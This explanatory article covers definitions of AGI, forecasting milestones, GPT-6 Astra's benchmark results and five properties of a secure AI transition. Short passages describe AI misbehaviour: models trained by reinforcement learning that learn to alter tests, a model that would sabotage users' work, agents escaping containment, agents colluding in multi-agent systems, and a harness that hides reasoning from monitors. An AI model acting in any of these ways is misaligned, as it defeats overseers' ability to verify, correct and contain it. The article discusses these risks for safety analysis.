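# From narrow AI to artificial general intelligence: how to judge the timelines and the security of the transition

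## Decide what counts as general AI and as a secure transition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches capable people across most intellectual work. For most of its history, the field produced narrow AI, systems that perform one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and cannot transfer the skill to anything else. Since about 2020, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built systems that use the same underlying model to write, program, translate and do mathematics. People now disagree about how far these systems are from AGI, when they will reach it, and whether anyone can keep them secure in the meantime.

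Nobody can check either half of the claim "general AI will arrive by 2028, and it will be safe" until its terms are defined. At least a dozen definitions of general AI are in circulation, and forecasters expect some of them to be met decades later than others. "Safe" covers several properties, and a system can have some of them and lack others.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has long been loosely defined. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed it again a few years afterwards as a book title, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained an AGI trigger, which gave the phrase contractual force. A fixed term has since replaced the trigger, and at the Astra launch on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president,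 Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

### What a model is and how it learns

A model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer turns the input, such as a board position or a sentence, into numbers and combines them with the weights to produce an output. Training finds good weights by comparing the model's output with a target, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The weights contain everything that training produces, so anyone who copies them has the model.

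Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For a sense of scale, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an example of narrow AI. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it play against versions of itself and strengthened whatever had led to wins. This second step is reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for certain outcomes and so learns to produce them. AlphaGo takes a Go board as input and outputs a move and an estimate of the chance of winning. It cannot take a question about tax law as input, and nothing in its weights would help it answer one.

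Developers first train a language model on a different task, predicting the next fragment of text across a large part of everything people have written. Predicting how a legal brief continues takes different knowledge from predicting how a proof or a computer program continues, and the same set of weights has to handle them all. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Since people can put almost any intellectual task into words, they can give the finished model tasks that nobody trained it for. It may not do those tasks well, and much of the dispute about AGI is over how well it does them.

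An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Astra works this way when it fills out forms or installs and troubleshoots software. Agents matter so much to security because their mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's bad sentence, such as deleting a database.

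### Generality, performance and autonomy

"General", "powerful" and "autonomous" describe different properties of an AI system, though people often use the words together in conversation. The standard scheme for distinguishing them is "Levels of AGI", proposed in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. As quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the scheme defines performance as the depth of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with people on a given task, and generality as their breadth, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level.

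The performance scale runs from no AI at level 0 to superhuman at level 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, defines "competent" as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" as the 90th, "virtuoso" as the 99th, and "superhuman" as better than every human. For a general system, these marks apply across most tasks in a non-physical range that includes learning new skills, according to a table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). AlphaGo is rated virtuoso but narrow, while the chatbots of 2024 are rated general but only "emerging", the level below competent.

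Autonomy is a third axis, describing how people and the system divide the work. A spam filter acts on millions of messages without human approval, yet it is very narrow. AlphaGo played at virtuoso level while a DeepMind engineer placed its stones on the board. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI by how well an outsider could apply them, rates the scheme highly for stating exactly what role autonomy plays. In that scheme, autonomy has its own scale and isn't required for any level of AGI. Other definitions do require it, and that difference alone can easily lead two people to disagree about whether a system is AGI.

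Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general. They propose five grades of generality instead, the highest being a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents the two proposals side by side. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the percentiles need to be specified further and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves the laboratory that wrote them in control of revisions.

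A system's level can depend on how "most" is interpreted. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on 60% of intellectual tasks and at the 10th percentile on the other 40%. It is a virtuoso AGI, one step from the top level, if "most" means more than half, but it does not even reach competent if "most" means nine tasks in ten. Real systems have similarly uneven profiles, so the ambiguity matters in practice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says it is still unclear how far today's systems are from matching human cognitive capabilities and proposes testing them one cognitive ability at a time.

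### The definitions in use

Forecasters mostly ignore the levels and name a single milestone. The wording needs checking at the source, because secondary accounts garble it.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term in the large surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. It refers to unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give that sense in their summary, but elsewhere they use a much weaker one from an older survey, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Most professions at a typical level and every task at a superior level are very different events. (The RAND report states openly that language models drafted most of its prose and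 that people checked it, which may or may not be how the two got mixed.)

The same surveys also ask about full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation has become automatable. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so full automation should be possible as soon as machines beat people at every task. Respondents nevertheless put it 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's word "automatable" refers to feasibility. A good part of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from the phrasing of the questions rather than from beliefs about machines.

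Metaculus, a website where members post probabilities for future events, instead uses checklists to define general AI. Its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, now known as the "weakly general AI" question, requires a single unified system to complete four tasks that a typical college graduate would find easy. The criteria for its harder question, about the "first general AI system", include assembling a model car. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, uses the same criteria. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this kind of list as both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags, so a system might automate scientific research long before it can build the car. But the list doesn't test work over long periods or original scientific insight, so a system could also pass and be unable to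 do most remote jobs.

The strictest definition for office work comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the human benchmark at the 90th-percentile professional. A footnote to the same post calls this "top human performance", which is a considerably higher bar, so the full wording in the body is the one to use.

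The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the word AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates track narrower milestones instead. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research without people, and it matches the best human researcher at judging which experiments are worth running. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, and in August 2026 the group used TED-AI as its definition of "AGI".

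| Milestone | What the system must do | Physical work | Cost limit | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task better than human workers, unaided | Included | Cheaper than people | Each respondent's own judgement |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Every occupation automatable | Included | Cheaper than people | Each respondent's own judgement |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a Loebner-type Turing test; score 90% on Winograd language puzzles; reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics; explore all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | None | None | Demonstration or credible developer statement; a vote of three in a dispute |
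| First general AI system (Metaculus, as copied by Manifold) | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test; average 90% on a broad knowledge test; solve 90% of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt | Assemble a 1:8 model Ferrari | None | Demonstration, credible developer statement, or a vote of three |
| AGI, LEAP panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation; be on sale | Excluded | Five times equivalent human labour | Agreement of more than half the panel |
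| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Alone, match the output of all the project's human coders working without AI | Excluded | 5% of the project's compute | A comparison inside the company |
| SAR (AI Futures Project) | Be an automated coder, and choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers | Excluded | 1% of the company's compute, beyond the coder's share | A comparison inside the company |
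| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Automate 95% of remote US jobs, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Excluded | Any tenth of those jobs at once on half of US AI compute | No named judge |

The automated-coder test is weaker than the phrase "full automation of coding" suggests, because it compares AI alone with people alone and leaves out the two working together. If a company's output were 1 with only human coders, 1 with only AI, and 3 with both, the AI would qualify as an automated coder, but dismissing the human coders would cut output by two thirds. Reaching the milestone would therefore not mean that programmers were no longer needed.

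Some definitions of general AI give a score instead of a date. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided intelligence into ten cognitive domains and adapted psychological tests to measure them. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57% on this scale, with large deficits in long-term memory. At the other extreme, "transformative AI" is defined only by its effects, which must amount to a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

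The choice of definition should depend on the decision it will inform. LEAP's definition suits someone worried about office jobs, since it includes price and availability. SAR is the better marker for the risk that AI development moves too fast for humans to supervise, even though a SAR might be very bad at most other work. A bet needs clear rules, so something like the Metaculus lists suits it, even though the feats they include are arbitrary. HLMI is mainly useful for comparing surveys over the years.

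Legislators needed a test that officials could apply. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition does not require parity with humans. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against intrusion. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* points out that definitions affect how well such a law can be enforced,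 and compute has the advantage of being measurable. Sarma and colleagues still call compute thresholds crude, because the same amount of compute can produce different levels of capability, developers can train to just under the threshold, and the figures are often secret.

Even people who agree on a precise definition of AGI can disagree about when it has arrived. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is operational deployment, when widely used products and workflows contain it. The third is societal transformation, when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. Electricity raised productivity in US manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two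 months), so the delay with electricity is a poor guide to the delay with AGI. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

The earliest stage matters most for security because a thief can copy a model, or an agent can escape its containment, before the product is released. Sarma and colleagues also warn that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may come before AGI on any definition, so a safety plan that begins only when AGI arrives would be too late.

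### GPT-6 Astra against each definition

After the Astra launch, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered neither a definition nor further evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such declarations confuse the debate and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a more careful remark by Brockman, who said that in a couple of years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Going through the definitions one by one is more useful than relying on Huang's or Brockman's verdict.

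Rough arithmetic shows that Astra meets the European definition. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity, the total is 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, training passes 10^25 operations after 250,000 seconds, just under three days. OpenAI described the run as its largest, so it surely lasted longer.

Astra clearly does not meet the definitions of HLMI or full automation of labour. Both cover every kind of work, including physical work, so one task it cannot do, such as repairing a roof, is enough to rule it out. Astra also falls short on the first-general-AI-system question, because the launch results concern computer tasks and no one has shown it directing a robot to assemble a model car.

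For LEAP's definition, the relevant evidence is performance on office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists OpenAI's own figures: 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. LEAP requires a system to beat a very good professional on 90% of tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is loose, because test designers pick hard tasks and a completion rate doesn't measure performance against a human. But scores this low make it very hard to believe that Astra could do this in every such occupation. It does not meet the definition, though formally the panel would have to vote.

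Under LEAP's definition, stronger safeguards against misuse can delay the arrival of AGI, because only the version on sale counts. OpenAI, for example, restricts Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users. A system that excelled at everything but refused security work for ordinary customers would arguably fail the definition, since the version they could buy would do worse than a good security tester. TED-AI has no such clause, as it concerns what the system could do, whether or not it is on sale. Astra probably falls short of TED-AI too, but this is less certain because the published scores are for the model as released, while the definition allows three months of preparation with a large company's resources.

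Astra is probably not an automated coder, but outsiders can't tell for certain because the answer depends on what OpenAI would lose by giving up its engineers or its AI. In August 2026, just before the launch, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up programmers about 2 times, compared with about 20 times at the automated coder milestone. A SAR has to be an automated coder first, so the same doubt applies to whether Astra is a SAR.

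The weakly-general-AI question is undecidable for a different reason, although Astra's abilities look most sufficient there. The SAT and the language puzzles are far below what it does elsewhere. But the Loebner Prize, the contest that set the standard for the Turing test, last took place in 2019. The criteria also allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably broken that condition, and outsiders cannot check. The rule was written to keep the test fair when datasets were small, but it now prevents any answer unless OpenAI makes a credible statement about the training data or the question's judges are lenient.

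The remaining definition, from OpenAI's own Charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not formally claim in the launch materials to have reached it. We cannot decide whether a system meets the definition as written, because "most" and "valuable" have no agreed reading and completion rates without human scores for comparison cannot show whether the system outperforms humans. The percentile levels of Morris and colleagues have the same problem. The most quoted result of the launch, Astra's near-perfect score on the puzzle games of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, does not settle the question under any of these definitions. The foundation that runs the benchmark rejects the score as proof of AGI, because closed games with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended world.

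### Five properties of a secure transition

"Safe" needs the same treatment. Five properties cover most of what people mean by it when they talk about advanced AI.

Containment means keeping an AI system within the computers, networks and permissions that people gave it. Alignment means that a system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Monitorability is how well people or other programs can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Protection against theft means keeping outsiders and unauthorized insiders from copying the model's weights. Resistance to misuse is how well the model and the safeguards around it prevent people with access from using it to do serious harm.

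A system can be contained, aligned or monitorable without having the other two properties. A model that would sabotage its users' work if it saw an opening is misaligned, even if it is contained on a computer with no network connection. If it also habitually writes out its plans in plain language, it becomes monitorable but no better aligned. An agent with good aims that does exactly what its operators ask is still not contained if an administrator has carelessly left a connection open from its machine to a customer's records.

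Protecting a model from theft is a separate problem from controlling how it behaves. If a perfectly obedient model is stolen from a badly guarded server, it will obey the thief, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Conversely, a company may guard its weights well and still sell access to a model that explains to any subscriber how to attack a power station. This distinction came up when the AI Futures Project graded the security of Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026. It denied both companies the level "SL3", protection against crime syndicates and insiders, because it judged that they were not yet secure against their own AI agents. It added that their position might look better if one counted only the security of the weights.

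Alignment and resistance to misuse can conflict. A model that faithfully pursues its user's aims is dangerous when the user is a criminal, so developers train it to refuse some requests, and each refusal departs slightly from what that user wanted. OpenAI presented Astra as its "most intelligent and aligned model", in the wording of Khaama Press. It also rated Astra as the first of its models to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning that the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in well-defended systems largely by itself. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the aims the model pursues and the second concerns what it could do for an attacker. The restriction to vetted users exists because good alignment alone would not prevent misuse.

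A transition is secure if all five properties hold for the most capable models at every step, before and after the chosen milestone. The claim about 2028 can now be checked against evidence. The claim is that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree by the end of 2028 that AGI exists, and that no frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) will cause serious harm, before or after then, through a failure of any of the five properties.

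A definition that requires all five properties is harder to meet than intuition suggests. Someone who is 90% confident in each property, and thinks they fail independently, should be only 0.9^5, or about 59%, confident that all five hold. The failures probably aren't independent, since a careless company is likely to be careless about several things at once. The figure could be anywhere from 50%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

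## Work out how narrow systems become general and what they still lack

How hard it is to secure general AI depends partly on how developers build it. One model on one company's servers raises different security problems from thousands of cooperating programs that belong to different firms. So far, researchers have generalized methods that first worked on a single game, trained single models on a large part of all written text, and turned those models into agents. Some researchers also expect general ability to come from linking many limited systems.

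### Widening a method that works on one task

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games and relied on the rules of Go. AlphaZero (2017) was given the rules but no human games, and it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. MuZero (2019) planned without the rules. Its network learned to predict which moves looked promising, how many points they would earn and who was likely to win, and the program searched through these predictions instead of real positions. The same program also learned dozens of Atari video games.

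Only the learning method became general. Each game still needed its own training run and weights, so a MuZero trained on chess can't play Go. The method also needs a score to learn from and an enormous number of practice games, and most human work provides neither. A lawyer, for example, can't try the same case ten million times to find out which argument wins.

Such systems would be fairly easy to contain, and most would be of little use to a criminal, because each does one thing. Alignment would depend on whether the score captures what people want, and a score that does so is easy to write for chess but very hard to write for running a hospital. The systems would be hard to monitor, since a planner like MuZero plans using lists of numbers and leaves no explanation in words.

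### Training one model on broad text

Predicting text of every kind takes many skills, and OpenAI's GPT series showed how capable a model trained to do it could become. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights and wrote passable paragraphs. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion and could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4 (2023). Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test rose from about 44% for GPT-3 to over 86% for several models by 2024, with human experts at about 90%.

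Developers got most of this by adding data and compute to a design from 2017, the transformer. They could plan for it using scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the resources spent on training. The relation is a power law, so each doubling of compute cuts the error by the same fraction. Suppose the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Doubling C multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Halving the error would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million times. Scaling laws can be used to forecast a model's error in predicting text, but not the point at which it can do a lawyer's job.

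With a single broad model, evaluators have one system to test and security teams have one file to protect, but anyone who steals that file gets all of the model's capabilities. Misuse is also harder to prevent than with a narrow system, because the text that teaches a model to help a biology student also teaches it things that would help a poisoner.

### Turning the model into an agent

From 2024, developers added a second stage of training, in which models wrote out intermediate steps before answering and reinforcement learning strengthened the sequences of steps that led to correct results. Tools extended this method from giving answers to taking actions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind a benchmark described below, gives two conditions for the method to work in a field: the underlying model must already know the field well, and there must be an exact way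 to check whether a result is correct. Programming meets both conditions, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Models also know contract negotiation well, but it has no exact check of whether a result is correct.

When a model reasons in words, overseers can read its reasoning, which makes it easier to monitor. Agents are harder to contain because they need access to files and networks to be useful. Reinforcement learning also creates a new alignment risk because it rewards whatever passes the check, so a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter the tests.

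### Coordinating many limited systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could be a growing collection of AI services, each performing bounded tasks. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost every task without any single system that could do them all. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) updated the idea for language-model agents and called the result "patchwork AGI".

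Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. It then assembles the report, which no agent in the group could have produced alone. Standard protocols now let agents from different developers find and call one another. Firms also have a financial reason to combine agents, because they will not pay for the best model when a cheap specialist is good enough. People may supply some of the missing skills. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives.

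Such a system has no single model to test. Even if each agent passed its safety tests, the agents could still collude, or the group could fail in a way that none of its members would alone. Tomašev and colleagues warn that general ability might emerge without anyone noticing, either gradually or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems their members can't solve alone, across many kinds of thinking. Assigning blame for a harmful result would also be hard, because dozens of agents with different owners might each have contributed a small part.

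They nevertheless think a network might be easier to govern than one powerful model. Messages and payments between agents are easier to see than what happens inside a model, and an operator can log, limit or stop them. Their plan has four layers: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Four layers that each missed one harmful action in ten would together miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently, but one in ten if they all missed the same actions. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility that the agents could be copies of one underlying model. Independence would then be doubtful, because the copies would share its blind spots. Drexler claims that the features of his own scheme would mitigate the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it, and that its services could empower bad actors.

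Most progress since then has come from turning single models into agents. Tomašev and colleagues began by observing that no individual model came close to the full range of human abilities. Companies have continued to expand what individual models can do, and the clearest measurements of one such ability come from a set of puzzle games.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers checked that random play would not get past the opening levels.

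An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a good human player finished a level in 10 actions and the AI took 20, its efficiency is 10/20, and the foundation squares this to give a level score of 25%. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. It earns (1 × 1) + (2 × 0.25) + (3 × 0.25) = 2.25 out of 15, or 15%. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

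The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because a game could qualify even if eight of the ten people didn't finish it.

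When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Scores rose quickly after that.

| Model | Games | What the model kept between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Its visible replies | 0.50% |
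| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Visible notes | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public (easier) | Visible notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public (easier) | Hidden reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Visible notes | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Visible notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Hidden reasoning and summaries | 99.9% |

The two Astra rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that gives it the game state, sends its moves back to the game and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and, when the record grows too long, replaces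 it with a summary.

In July, OpenAI found that the official harness of the time had hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance by discarding its reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game afresh on each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. But the headline goes too far, because the same two settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, and on easier games. In the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, and memory added another 37 points for a model that was already good at the games.

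The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing companies, but 99.9% is a better estimate of what Astra can do on these games when set up properly, because the adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. Gains from hand-built harnesses can be limited to particular games. In a harness that researchers at Duke designed around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Opus 5, against an official 30.16%. This vendor claim is weak evidence unless the games were private, since the foundation has published a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

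The gap between the harnesses matters for security. An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities in a plain harness may measure the equivalent of 62.7%, while an attacker or a paying customer gets the equivalent of 99.9% from the same weights. The stronger configuration is also harder to monitor. ARC Prize notes that it can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves, whereas the Standard harness leaves everything the model remembers in readable notes.

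Astra's result is strong evidence of fast learning in a new environment. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels when run in the adapter at its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. By November 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, though probably with the more generous harness.

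Astra is weaker on price. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if spread over the 55 semi-private games. The human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed. On work with that cost ratio, Astra would exceed the price limit in the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which is five times the cost of human labour.

### Abilities that current systems lack

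Learning in ARC-AGI-3 happens within one game. The model writes notes and reasons from them, but its weights don't change, and unless someone saves the notes, the next conversation starts without them. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of the older ARC puzzles, likewise uses "skill acquisition" to mean inferring a rule inside a task, as opposed to learning over the long term. A new employee, by contrast, is noticeably better at the job after six months. A 2024 competition entry reached 53.5% on the first ARC benchmark by changing the model's weights during use. On large models this is costly, and new learning can damage old skills. It would also undermine safety testing, because customers now use the same weights that evaluators tested, and a model that kept learning would drift away from the version that passed.

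Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Real agents do better than this if they catch their own errors, and worse if an early mistake misleads them. Loosely specified work is also hard to train for, because training needs a result that can be checked. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal, but every level has one, and the game shows when the player has reached it. A manager who asks for a better way to welcome new staff can't provide such a signal, during training or afterwards. Astra's 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows is consistent with this, but the next section measures the length of task a model can complete (its time horizon), which is a better guide to how fast the gap is closing.

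Whether models still need far more examples than people depends on which examples one counts. Given a new ARC puzzle, the best models now infer the rule from a handful of examples, as people do, but some of that ability may come from heavy practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3, given an ARC puzzle as bare integers, referred to the colours ARC assigns to them, though the prompt didn't include those colours. The benchmark's designers suspect that developers' training data covered the puzzle format so densely that models hardly needed to adapt to new puzzles. The November results give this some support, since one DeepSeek model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on the older puzzles therefore doesn't guarantee the ability to learn a new game. ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its games private to limit such practice, but outsiders can't tell how many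 similar games a developer has generated for training.

Physical skill is the most visible gap. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, says that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. The gap rules out AGI only under definitions that include physical work, and an agent doesn't need physical skill to break into a computer.

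### Whether scaling is enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI experts, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is weaker evidence against AGI by 2028 than it looks. "Current approaches" could have meant only larger text models, or it could have included reasoning, reinforcement learning and tools. A respondent could also have answered "very unlikely" while expecting a new method to succeed within three years. Finally, the survey predates every result in the table of game scores.

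Chollet has made the most precise objection. He argued that a model trained on text retrieves and blends patterns from its training data, and so fails on problems unlike that data, however large the model grows. His evidence was the first ARC benchmark, released in 2019. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored about 10% on it, while people scored above 95%. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He was right about models trained only to predict text. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, models without a reasoning stage did poorly on the 2019 puzzles.

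But developers overcame the limit by adding a reasoning stage to the same kind of model rather than replacing it. Chollet prefers to combine deep learning with programs that a system writes for each new problem, and Astra did something close to that in one test. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then a combat solver, then a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. The most recent statement bearing Chollet's name is ARC Prize's September post on Astra, which he reviewed before publication. In it, ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but declines to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals. This objection is considerably narrower than the one from 2025.

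LeCun's position has changed less. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he called large language models a dead end and explained why he had left Meta to found AMI Labs. The company builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change and what an action will cause. Its method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, turns an observation into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what comes next. It can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, that a model predicting every word or pixel has to guess.

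One of his arguments compares the amount of data a large model and a child receive. According to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, he estimates the model's training text at 20 trillion fragments of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes. So the child has received more data than the model, all of it about the physical world. But the calculation counts only raw bytes. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while a page of physics condenses centuries of observation, so we can't tell from the totals which source one can learn more from.

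Astra built models of game environments it had not seen before and planned within them, which counts against the strong form of LeCun's view, that language models can do neither. Its results don't rule out the weaker form, that language models can't do this in the physical world, because the games are turn-based and deterministic. LeCun granted in October 2026 that current systems do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Even if he is right about everything else, AI could automate a large part of office work and AI research while robots remained clumsy.

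Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning can reach general intelligence without explicit symbolic reasoning. Astra's solvers offer evidence for both sides of that argument, because the symbolic programs helped but the language model wrote them itself. Marcus's latest reported comment, a September reply to Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI, was about definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus now relies on ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. A model that failed them might still qualify as AGI under LEAP's definition.

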